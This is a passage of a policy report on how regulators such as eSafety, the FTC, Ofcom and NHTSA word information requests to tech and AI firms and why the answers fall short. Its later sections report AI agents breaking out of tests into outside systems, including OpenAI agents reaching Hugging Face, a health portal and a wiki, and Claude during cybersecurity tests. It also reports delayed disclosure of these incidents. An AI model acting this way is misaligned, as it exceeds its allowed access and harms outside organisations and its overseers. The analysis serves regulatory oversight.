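On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent one-off notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. All four provide AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends, confidants or romantic partners. The notices covered July to September 2025 and asked about age checks, safety staff, the models behind each service, training data, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and the filtering of user inputs and model outputs.

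AI companion apps account for a small part of children's use of chatbots. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, in which 79% had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8% had used a companion. The FTC's study includes OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, so it covers more of the chatbots that children are likely to use. Character.AI had to answer both eSafety and the FTC.

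Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before the notice was dated, but it still answered questions about the preceding three months. A regulator that asks about a past period can learn about a service that has already left the market.

eSafety published its report in March 2026, about five months after sending the notices. None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, on users stating their own age, or on both. Neither Chai nor Nomi stated that it reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Chub AI did not check what its models produced and relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content. The answers on three other subjects differed widely:

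| Service | Trust and safety staff | Models with tools to filter users' prompts | Answer on error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | All models | Its methods did not produce an error rate |
| Chai | 6.5 | 33% of models; no tools on 22%; an outside partner hosted 11%; the rest were out of scope | "High", "medium" or "low", depending on the tool |
| Chub AI | None dedicated | 56% for new child abuse material; none for self-harm or pornography | It had no error rates |
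| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | 67% for new child abuse material; 50% for self-harm and pornography | It no longer recorded some and did not know others |

The most important gap in the answers, shown in the last column, is that no company supplied a full set of the error rates and confidence scores eSafety had requested for every tool. As a result, eSafety could report how many models had a filter but did not comment on how well the filters worked. Character.AI, for example, had tools for users' prompts on every model, but such tools can still miss much of what they should catch.

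Other answers had gaps because the companies relied on outside suppliers. An external partner hosted one of Chai's own models, and Chai said this partner checked what users typed but not what the model produced. Chub AI used models that others had built, and gave answers only about the later fine-tuning data, not the original training data. A companion service may not know what data was used to train a model it downloaded, so a regulator would have to question the model's developer.

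Some of the figures are also hard to compare. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation during the three months, compared with 8 at Chai and 2 at Nomi. Character.AI is the largest of the four services and has far more people to review reports, so the figures do not show that it was the most dangerous.

eSafety did no technical tests or independent research to verify the answers, and its report contains a contradiction of its own. In the main text, Nomi lacked tools to detect self-harm in what its models produced on 17% of its models, but the description of the accompanying chart gives 83%. The two figures suggest very different services. A reader cannot tell from the report which is right, which is a good reason for regulators to publish the underlying answers where they can.

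The companies changed their services after receiving the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, and Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March, it no longer offered free access in Australia. The notices may have contributed, but most of Australia's new binding codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March, so the companies might have made the same changes without the notices.

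### What the Digital Duty of Care changes

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, has argued for the power to obtain companies' internal documents and usage data. Speaking to a Senate committee about the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, she said that letting platforms report their own numbers "is really like relying on the accused to write their own confession", according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety boss seeks easier access to documents*.

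Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, and it will take effect in a year, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* notes that the law covers AI chatbot providers as well as social media, games and apps. Under the September draft, the Commissioner could compel companies to produce information and documents and to prepare transparency reports on the safety of their services, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The House of Representatives amended the bill after its introduction, so the final powers may differ in detail.

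The power to demand documents would have let officials ask for test results when a companion service said it had no error rates, and work out a rate themselves. The law also allows the regulator to investigate platforms through anonymous "sock puppet" accounts. An official could open an account as a 13-year-old and see whether the chatbot starts a sexual conversation, instead of relying on the company's description of its filters. DIGI, an industry group, objects that fake accounts and access to information about people's use of online services raise serious privacy issues.

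Services must also carry out annual risk assessments, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*. These should give officials a regular document to check other answers against. However, companies may have less incentive to be candid. The law replaces the non-binding Expectations with a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. Once that duty applies, a company that admits to having no safety staff could be giving evidence against itself.

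The new law is still about online safety, and it might not cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer system. OpenAI took three months to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached the country's main health portal, according to The Straits Times. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, and both said they would welcome being legally required to notify them.

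### Ofcom's information notices

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 100 lets it send a company an information notice, a binding demand for information that Ofcom needs for its online safety work. The notice must specify the information and explain why Ofcom needs it. Ofcom can also tell a company to generate information it does not yet hold, or to run a test while officials watch remotely. If Ofcom had received Chub AI's answer about error rates, it could have told the company to measure them.

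The Act's duties cover only certain kinds of service, and many chatbots do not clearly fit them. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to services that let people share AI-generated content, or chatbots they have made, with other users. It also applies to AI tools that search several websites or databases and to those that can generate pornographic material. A chatbot that interacts only with its user and has neither of these capabilities may fall outside the Act.

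These categories limited what Ofcom could investigate in the Grok case. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people and share them there. The following month, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of how the Act applies to chatbots. Both services used the same technology, but people on X were sharing the images with other users. Also in February, the British government announced that it would bring all AI chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

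Ofcom can send a notice to some companies outside these categories if they appear to hold information it needs. For example, it could ask the supplier of a model how the filters in a regulated companion app work. The question must still serve Ofcom's online safety work, so Ofcom could not use this power simply to find out how a developer protects its weights or how often its agents escape during internal tests. Britain's AI Security Institute studies such risks, but it tests companies' models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand answers.

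Ofcom does not routinely publish replies to information notices, and the law restricts what it can disclose about a business without that business's consent. Separately, the Act allows Ofcom to require the largest services to produce and publish yearly transparency reports.

### The regimes compared

Of the five regimes, only the EU's specifically covers the development and security of general-purpose models. Australia's is the only one under which a regulator has published AI companies' answers company by company.

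| Regime | Who can be asked | Subjects | Are answers published by name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: request under Article 91 of the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Compliance with the AI Act, including testing, security, systemic risk and copyright | No. The Commission has published neither the first answers nor a full list of recipients |
| US: 6(b) order | Most companies within the FTC's jurisdiction; ten or more recipients generally require clearance | Business conduct and practices; so far AI partnerships and companion chatbots | Recipients yes, but confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymously |
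| US: civil investigative demand | Companies under investigation and others that may hold evidence | Possible violations of the law, here consumer protection | Not normally, although evidence may become public in a court case |
| Australia: transparency notice | Online services covered by the Online Safety Act, including AI companions | How the service meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations | Yes, in summaries that leave out some sensitive information |
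| Britain: Ofcom information notice | Regulated online services and others that hold relevant information | Matters Ofcom needs for its online safety work | Not routinely |

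## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

When eSafety asked companion services for error rates, Chai replied "high", "medium" or "low". An official who wants a percentage has to ask for one and say what it is a percentage of. The full text of the FTC's 2025 order to chatbot companies is public and shows how lawyers handle this. It contains 23 numbered questions, called specifications, and 32 definitions.

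### The wording of the FTC's chatbot order

The FTC defines an AI companion as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. A company therefore cannot leave out a general assistant merely because it isn't marketed as a companion. A "user" is a person who is in the United States, or who the company presumes is there, so worldwide totals would not answer a question about users.

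Specification 8 calls for monthly figures on each product, including subscribers, active users and the time people spend chatting. For time and frequency, the FTC asks for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. The median alone would not show how much the heaviest users chat. If the median user of a chatbot spends ten minutes a day on it and the 95th percentile is five hours, one user in twenty spends at least five hours a day on it.

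Each company must also explain how it defines a chat session. The FTC will learn how the definitions differ, but it still won't be able to compare the figures directly. If a user writes at 9:00, 9:20 and 10:30, a company that ends a session after 15 minutes of inactivity counts three sessions. A company that waits 30 minutes counts two, and one that waits two hours counts one. The FTC could have set a single cut-off and told the companies to recalculate their figures from their logs.

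Companies must break these figures down by age. The order lists users under 13, from 13 to 17, under 18, from 18 to 24, and 25 or over, plus any other bands below 25 that a company already uses. Some of these groups overlap, so Specification 8 calls for "mutually exclusive" ones to avoid counting anyone twice. The order does not tell companies how to establish a user's age. A company that trusts the birth dates users enter will count some 12-year-olds as adults, so officials need to read the figures alongside Specification 16, which covers age checks.

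The standard period runs from 1 January 2022 until the company has fully complied. A company that finishes in November therefore covers a shorter period than one that finishes the following March, although officials can end both sets of monthly figures at the same month. Several specifications, including the one on research into harm, have no time limit, so a company cannot withhold a study on the grounds that it dates from 2021.

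Specification 10 deals with sexually themed conversations, particularly with minors. The FTC asks for a narrative of how the company decided what to allow, documents showing the decision-making, and statistics on how common such outputs are. The documents let officials check the narrative against what employees wrote at the time, and the statistics show what users received.

The statistics may still be hard to compare, because the order neither defines "sexually themed" nor specifies what to measure prevalence against. If a chatbot had 1,000 conversations of 50 messages each, and 100 sexually themed messages were spread over 20 of those conversations, the company could truthfully report 0.2% of messages or 2% of conversations.

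Complaints raise a similar problem. The order requires companies to sort them by "Common Complaint Topics", meaning each company's ten most frequent topics, excluding any it already considers a negative impact. A company that recognises self-harm as a negative impact would leave it off this list, while a less careful competitor might put it at the top. Other questions cover negative impacts, so the FTC should still receive the information, but it cannot compare the two lists directly.

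The order is stricter about narrative answers. Wherever it tells a company to "Describe in Detail", the company must explain each material change during the period, including its date and the reasons for it. For example, a company that tightened its filters a week before the order arrived would have to explain that change as well as describe the new filters.

If a company cannot answer a question fully, it must give what it has and explain what is missing and why. Within 14 days it must also list the questions it cannot fully answer because it does not hold the information, and name whoever does. The full report is due after 45 days, so officials have about a month to approach a supplier or ask for a substitute.

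### Why raw incident counts mislead

Two accurate answers to the same question can mislead when compared. In a hypothetical case, a regulator asks two developers how many security incidents their AI agents caused last year. Developer A reports 12 and Developer B reports 90, so B looks 7.5 times worse. But A counted only cases in which an agent reached a system outside the company, while B also counted attempts that its controls blocked. B also used its agents far more than A did.

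| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 90 |
| Incidents that meet A's narrower definition | 12 | 15 |
| Agent runs | 2 million | 30 million |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 6 | 3 |
| Incidents per million runs on A's definition | 6 | 0.5 |

On the common definition, A's rate is 12 times B's. The regulator needs both the common definition and the number of runs to see this. With only the common definition, B would still look slightly worse, with 15 incidents to A's 12.

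B can sort its 90 incidents by A's definition, but A may not have logged the blocked attempts it would need to use B's. For past periods, officials may have to accept the narrowest definition any recipient used, and require every recipient to log the wider category from then on. It also helps to ask for one line per incident, stating whether the agent got out, whose system it reached and what damage it did, so that officials can sort the incidents themselves.

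B's low rate could also reflect poor monitoring. To match A's rate, B would have to have had 180 incidents and missed 165 of them. That would be an extraordinary failure, but officials cannot judge how likely it is unless they also ask how each developer detects incidents.

The question also needs to define a run. If A counts each task as one run but B's software splits each task into 20, B's 30 million runs are only 1.5 million tasks. B then has the higher incident rate after all, at 10 per million tasks to A's 6.

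Ambiguity about dates causes smaller errors. If an agent escapes in December and staff discover it in February, one developer may count the incident in the first year and another in the second. The request should specify whether to count incidents by the date they happened or the date they were discovered.

Officials must also specify which companies in a group an answer covers. The FTC's order covers a separate subsidiary's information only if the recipient already has it, so two groups with identical businesses could report different totals if only one shares data internally. For an incident request, developers must count runs and incidents across the same companies. A developer that counted incidents only at the parent company but runs across the whole group would understate its incident rate.

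A blank cell in a table can mean that the figure is zero, that the developer did not measure it, or that the question does not apply. If officials treat every blank as zero, the developer with the weakest monitoring can appear to have the best record. Recipients should therefore enter "0", "not measured" or "not applicable", and give a reason for either of the last two.

Even a true zero may need explaining. According to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, Google received no user reports of child sexual exploitation on Google Messages worldwide in the second half of 2025. Users had to complete a long and complicated web form to make such a report, so the zero is weak evidence of how much abuse took place.

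### Crash reports from self-driving vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, carefully defines the crashes that companies must report but doesn't collect the denominator needed to calculate a crash rate. It has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, under its *Standing General Order 2021-01*. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets.

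It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated driving systems, it must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away and many that cause only property damage.

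NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) leaves companies little room to argue that an event does not count. A company has "notice" of a crash once it has information from any source, including a press report or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A system also counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not turn on. Under a similar rule, a developer of AI agents could not wait for its own investigation to confirm an agent's escape before reporting it.

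The standard form covers the vehicle's make, model and year, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit, the damage and the most severe injury alleged. It also asks whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the company designed it for, and includes a space for a narrative. The company must complete every field or say why it cannot.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 version reduced the reporting burden. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while officials often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also removed some fields and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash when they had nothing to add. It estimates the burden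 at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

The 2025 version also ended the monthly reports in which companies confirmed that they had no crashes to report. This saves work, but when a company files nothing, officials now have to judge whether it had nothing to report or failed to report a crash. They face the same problem with AI incident reports. NHTSA checks police records, press coverage and consumer complaints for unreported crashes.

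NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about comparing companies' crash totals. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their vehicles almost immediately. Others learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and may never hear that the automation was on. A company with better data can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose vehicles are no safer. Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

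Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted more data. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order was an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The agency said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden, and that officials could request mileage when they investigated a particular crash.

That is a reasonable position for an agency looking for defects, because a single report can be enough to prompt an investigation. But a regulator that sends a sector-wide request in order to compare firms must ask for the denominator from the start. The extra work would vary by firm. The operator of a driverless fleet probably knows its mileage already, and reporting one monthly figure would add little work compared with the roughly two hours that NHTSA estimates each crash report takes. A manufacturer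 whose customers' cars transmit little data would find mileage much harder to report.

### Closed and open questions

Closed questions ask for a number or a choice from a list, so officials can tabulate the answers. Open questions let recipients explain, and can reveal a practice or problem the regulator had not thought of. But ten developers asked to describe their approach to monitoring may each cover different things, so their answers can be hard to compare.

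A true answer to a closed question can leave out as much as a vague essay. In the first round of eSafety's notices on child sexual abuse, Microsoft said that it checked images attached to Outlook emails against databases of known abuse material. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* notes that the check covered only outgoing emails sent from North America. "Yes" would have been a true answer to "Do you scan attachments in Outlook?", but most readers would have taken it to mean all attachments. Similarly, Snap used language analysis to detect sexual extortion in chats, but only on messages that users had already reported.

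Questions about AI safety need the same follow-up. If a regulator asks whether outside experts tested a model before release, it should also ask for the dates, the number of testers, the version they tested and whether its safeguards were on. It can then ask an open question about what the testers could not examine and why. Specification 12 of the FTC's order has a similar structure. For each assessment of harm before release, the company must give the product version, the date, the measures and thresholds it used, any safeguards it rejected and the job title of the person who approved the release. Officials can put most of these facts in a table, and they can question the company's reasons for rejecting a safeguard.

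Regulators who want to compare answers should ask mostly closed questions. Open questions are more useful in a first request on an unfamiliar subject, when regulators do not yet know which options to list. They can then turn common answers into fixed choices for the next round.

### Asking once or every six months

A single request shows only what firms did in one period, so regulators can repeat it to see whether firms changed. eSafety's six-monthly notices on child sexual abuse, which began in July 2024 and run for two years, are an example from outside AI.

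During the first period, Discord was testing a tool that analyses messages for signs of sexual extortion. It then dropped the trial, saying the results were not accurate enough. A one-off notice in 2024 would have recorded the trial as progress, and readers of the report a year later would not have known it had ended.

At Snap, by contrast, moderators' median time to reach a decision after a report of possible abuse material fell from 1 hour 30 minutes to 11 minutes between the first two rounds, according to eSafety. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and some might still take days. eSafety could find out by also asking for the 95th percentile. Snap also supplied these figures itself, and eSafety said in its first report that it had not tested every answer.

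Answers from repeated rounds can be compared only if the reporting periods are clear. eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) gives the first period as 15 June to 15 December 2024, but the later summaries give the start date as 15 July. A company that received 6,000 user reports in that period would have averaged 1,000 a month if it began in June, or 1,200 if it began in July. The next period began on 1 January 2025, so neither period covers the last two weeks of December. The group of companies also changed when Skype closed in May 2025, leaving seven in the third round.

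Improving a question between rounds makes the new answers harder to compare with earlier ones. NHTSA kept its 30-second rule partly for this reason. In 2025 it narrowed the reporting of minor crashes, so totals would probably fall even if the vehicles drove no better. A regulator that has to change a definition can ask for figures under both the old and new definitions for one round, which shows how much of any change comes from the wording.

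Speed is another difficulty. eSafety published its third report on 14 July 2026, more than six months after the period it covered had ended (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*). An AI developer might have replaced its main model by then. An AI regulator could ask a short set of questions about incidents, runs and detection methods every few months, and ask longer questions about policies once a year.

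### Testing a draft without giving up control

Officials often don't know which records recipients keep. If none of ten developers logs agent runs, each will have to estimate or refuse when asked for incidents per million runs. The regulator could find this out before sending the request by testing the question with two or three of them. Recipients' complaints can also be right. NHTSA's one-day deadline, for example, added work without getting officials to a crash any sooner.

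However, a company consulted on the questions months in advance can rewrite its policies to suit them or argue that a damaging question is unworkable. Officials can limit this by asking about a period that ended before the consultation began, because a new policy cannot change how many agents escaped last year. They can also show companies only the definitions and blank data tables, and go through them with the engineers who keep the logs. Former employees and outside evaluators, rather than the companies, could test the more sensitive questions.

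The FTC left most of this discussion until after it had sent the order. In its cover letter of 10 September 2025, the FTC (2025) told each company to arrange a call by 25 September about the timing and format of its answers. The FTC also encouraged them in the order to suggest narrower searches or changes to the definitions. Since each company talks to FTC staff separately, one could get a narrower definition of a complaint while six others kept the original, and their figures would no longer be comparable. Staff can avoid this by offering every recipient the same change.

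NHTSA also takes questions after a company has received its order, but under the order, sending a question does not pause the deadline. A company can therefore get clarification but cannot gain time by asking for it.

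## How answers fall short

Precisely worded requests prevent some poor answers, but a recipient can still send nothing, reply late, leave out documents or answer a narrower question than the one asked. Few public examples involve AI developers. The fullest accounts of poor answers come from two FTC studies, one of pharmacy benefit managers and one of social media companies.

### No answer

Developers risk little by not answering when a request is voluntary. Six submitted no report to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and their scores measure only what each company publishes. A developer that tests its models carefully but publishes little about it would score badly, so a regulator that used the scores to find firms with weak safety practices could pick the wrong ones.

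No AI developer is publicly known to have left a binding request entirely unanswered. If one did, the regulator would have little to prove beyond the missed deadline. Incomplete answers are better documented. eSafety, for example, has fined X Corp over an incomplete reply, and the companion services left gaps in their answers when it asked for error rates.

### Late answers

Pharmacy benefit managers are middlemen that influence which medicines American patients can get and at what price. On 6 June 2022 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to the six largest, which manage nearly 95% of the prescriptions filled in the United States. In 2023 it sent further orders to three companies that negotiate rebates for them. In July 2024, more than two years after the first orders, the FTC published an interim staff report and said that several of the managers had not been "forthcoming and timely" and still had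 not completed their submissions. It warned that it could take them to court.

The missing material weakened the report. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that staff had relied heavily on public information and on more than 1,200 public comments. Over 160 of the comments were anonymous, and nobody could verify their claims. Others came from businesses that have contracts with the pharmacy benefit managers and might gain from regulation. The report's findings on how the managers pay pharmacies covered only two drugs.

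In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter (2024) defended the comments as a balance to what the FTC hears from well-resourced companies. They added that the managers had had ample opportunity to supply their own data, and that some still had not done so. This is a fair reply to the managers, but it does not make anonymous comments easier to check.

The FTC's second interim report covered many more drugs and found that the three largest managers and their pharmacies had taken in over $7.3 billion above the drugs' estimated acquisition costs between 2017 and 2022. The first report had put the figure at nearly $1.6 billion for two cancer drugs in under three years. The gap between the two figures shows how small a part of the market the FTC could describe two years into its study, but it does not measure how much the FTC missed because answers came late, since the reports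 cover different periods.

The commissioners disagreed about who was to blame for the two-year delay. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, noted that Khan had complained about late answers almost five months earlier and that the agency had still done nothing to enforce its orders. He also suspected that work on another rule had drawn staff away from the study. Khan and colleagues denied this, saying that different specialists worked on the two projects, and accused the companies of "stonewalling". The delay may therefore reflect the agency's conduct as well as the companies'.

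They also disagreed about revealing that some submissions were incomplete. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak criticised the decision, while the majority considered it a necessary part of a progress report. The FTC listed every recipient in its announcement without identifying the late ones, so any that had answered in full and on time shared the embarrassment.

### Missing documents in the Bing case

The best-documented shortfall involving a request about AI arose under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 14 March 2024 the European Commission sent questionnaires about the risks of generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X (ClickOnDetroit, 2024). LinkedIn received a request the same day, but about advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*.

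The Commission asked how the eight services limited risks such as the viral spread of deepfakes. The law already required them to assess and reduce such risks, so they should have had relevant documents. They had until 5 April to answer the questions about protecting elections and until 26 April for the others, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*.

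Microsoft's first reply about Bing did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May the Commission adopted a binding decision requiring Microsoft to provide, by 27 May, internal documents and data missing from that reply. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) identifies two features at issue, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. Officials suspected that Bing might have broken the law over AI-generated false statements, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

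If Microsoft missed the new deadline, the Commission could fine it up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. It could also fine the company up to 1% for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Microsoft's first answer was incomplete, but the announcement does not list the missing documents or explain why the company left them out. Microsoft may have refused to provide them, overlooked them or thought the question did not cover them. The Commission did not accuse it of giving false information.

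The gap also caused delay. Even if Microsoft met the second deadline, officials would have received the full material 74 days after first asking for it, shortly before the European Parliament elections in June. If some of the documents were covered by the election questions, the Commission waited six weeks after the 5 April deadline before compelling Microsoft to produce them.

The decision concerned only Microsoft, which does not prove that the other seven services had answered fully. On 8 May the Commission had asked X for more details of its risk assessment for generative AI tools (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). But that request was part of a wider case already open against X, so it is weak evidence that X's March answers were deficient.

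The Commission said it would assess Microsoft's reply and might open formal proceedings. It does not appear to have published the reply or its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threat of fines produced the documents.

### Answers to a different question

A recipient can also respond to every question without providing what the regulator asked for. The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), the staff report on its social media study, contains several examples. The FTC sent identical orders to nine companies, including Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and ByteDance, and their answers covered 2019 and 2020.

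One question asked each company to identify every outside organisation with which it shared personal information, and to describe the information and the purpose in detail. No company provided a complete list. Some gave examples, others claimed a list was impossible, and a few named only the organisations with which they had signed a formal contract.

Many answers about why companies shared personal information gave equally little detail. A company would name a category of recipient, such as "vendor", and a broad purpose, such as legal compliance. When FTC staff asked for clarification, several companies repeated their earlier answer or refused to respond. Some also failed to say what types of personal information they shared, so the FTC could not make a general finding on this, even though other companies had answered the question properly.

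In his preface to the report, Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, accused many of the companies of giving "limited, incomplete, or unhelpful responses" that appeared to have been crafted to avoid revealing key information. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called the preface "strongly-worded" and said that including one in a staff report departed significantly from the agency's usual practice.

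The staff were more cautious about motive than Levine was. They wrote that the poor answers on data sharing could indicate "an inability or unwillingness" to account for it. The report does not attribute individual answers to named companies, so outsiders can't test either explanation. The descriptions of what was missing are stronger evidence than Levine's view of why it was missing.

An AI regulator could have the same problem when it asks who has had access to an unreleased model. A developer might list the outside testers it has contracts with and leave out a cloud provider whose engineers can also access the model. Every name on the list would be correct, and officials comparing ten such lists would not see that this one was shorter because the developer had answered a narrower question.

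### Private definitions and policy documents

Some social media companies narrowed a question by answering only about what they did intentionally. The FTC reports that a minority said they did not "deliberately" collect information about people's shopping, although they admitted they could learn about it from how people used the service. One company said it did not collect such information even though people could buy things through its service. Several said they did not intentionally track users on other social media services, but still received data about that activity when, for example, one of those services advertised with them.

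An AI developer could answer, "we did not knowingly allow any agent to access an outside system". This would be true even if an agent had accessed one without permission, which is what the regulator wants to find out.

Most of the social media companies said their services were not directed to children and that they did not knowingly hold information collected from children. Most of these services do not allow children to create accounts, but children can lie about their age. Bedoya described the "absurd result" that companies claimed their software could detect a user aged 13 or 14 but not one under 13. Some companies inferred only ages above 13, so their software could not have found a younger child.

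Companies may interpret a term differently even when the order defines it. The FTC defined a "user metric" as each measure of how a user interacts with a website or app, and the companies reported collecting between 5 and 135 per service. Some services probably collected more than others, but one company might also have counted messages sent and messages received as two metrics while another counted them as one.

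Companies can also describe their rules when the regulator needs to know what happened. The social media companies pointed to privacy policies, internal procedures and standard contracts to explain the limits on data sharing. Some contracts required a supplier to use the data only for the agreed purpose. No company described an audit or other ongoing check that the recipients obeyed these terms. Such checks may have existed, but the contracts show only what the recipients promised.

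The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer attaching its published safety framework when a regulator asks how often its monitoring caught an agent misbehaving. No regulator has published an example of this in reply to a binding request about model safety, though Chai's reply about error rates came close.

### Too much material

A very long answer can be as hard to use as a short one. When the FTC asked the social media companies which characteristics they recorded about users, some gave only broad categories and others sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries. Companies that had not bought or received data from outsiders could generally give a clear list.

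The spreadsheets may have been an honest answer, because the order asked for each characteristic, and a company that recorded thousands would have answered incompletely if it had listed fifty. The FTC, however, questioned whether companies that could not succinctly identify what they tracked could prevent its misuse.

There is no public example of an AI developer overwhelming a regulator with documents. However, if a developer sent 100,000 pages and an official spent two minutes on each, reading them would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Ten such responses could occupy 20 officials for a year, half the number who worked on AI safety at the AI Office shortly before its powers began.

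Unlike other kinds of poor answer, a flood of documents may contain the fact the regulator needs. If an incident is described on page 61,000, officials may miss it, and the developer can later say truthfully that it disclosed the incident. Officials can reduce this risk by requiring a direct answer to each question, with the page numbers of the supporting documents.

### Firms that do not know

Some companies cannot answer because they never kept the records. The FTC asked the social media companies how many users had changed their privacy settings or asked to see, correct, move or delete their data. Most companies did not record changes to settings, and none recorded every kind of change and request. Some had begun counting only in early 2020, in response to a new California privacy law, so they had no figures for 2019.

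In the AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, the developer had the records but had not examined them. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own past cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude, its AI model, could have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins that it disclosed at the end of July.

According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests later that day after finding the first evidence. CyberScoop reported that the three incidents consisted of six runs, all involving Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic.

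The date of the first incident is less certain. Defense One (2026) reported that the runs under review dated back to April, which does not establish that a break-in happened that early. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the incidents themselves between April and July, but in a summary marked as AI-generated. If the earliest was in April, Anthropic did not know about it for about three months.

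A regulator that had asked Anthropic in June whether any of its models had entered an outside system might therefore have received a sincere but false "no", even though the evidence was already in the company's files. According to CRN, Claude concluded in one run that its target was real and stopped the attack, but Anthropic found the case only when it went looking.

Only six of the 141,006 runs were at issue, or about one in 23,500, so a quick check would probably have missed them. If Anthropic had examined 1,000 runs at random before answering, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. It would have had to examine about 15,400 for a better-than-even chance. A regulator that asks for the number of incidents should also ask how many runs the developer searched and how it chose them. Without those details, the answers to the AI Office's November questions about escaped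 agents will be hard to interpret.

Anthropic's search had limits too, as it covered only cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. The total of three therefore doesn't cover other kinds of test or customers' use of Claude. According to CyberScoop, the company plans to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and improve its tools for investigating them. These changes could uncover more cases, so its next count could be higher even if its models behave better.

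An answer can also become incomplete soon after a company sends it. OpenAI's first account of the July incident concerned Hugging Face. By 30 July the company had disclosed that the agent had also accessed accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). A developer that told a regulator about one affected organisation in the first days might have reported everything it knew. Unless the request also required corrections, officials could have continued to think that only one organisation was affected.

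Another OpenAI case shows why a regulator should not assume that a company was unaware of an incident it failed to report. Earlier in 2026, a group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. The employees' account is anonymous and disputed, but Fortune also described strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew.

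Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it needed to disclose more and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, testing and use. The lack of a standard may explain why a company hesitates to volunteer an incident, but it would be a poor excuse for omitting that incident when a regulator has asked for all of them.

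Regulators cannot tell from outside whether a company has missed an incident or found it and kept quiet. OpenAI took three months to tell the Australian government about the breach of its health portal, which could reflect weak monitoring, slow disclosure or both. Regulators can separate the two by asking when each incident happened, when anyone at the company first learned of it and when the company told the organisation affected. These dates show how much of the delay came from detecting the incident and how much from disclosing it.

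## Why firms leave answers incomplete

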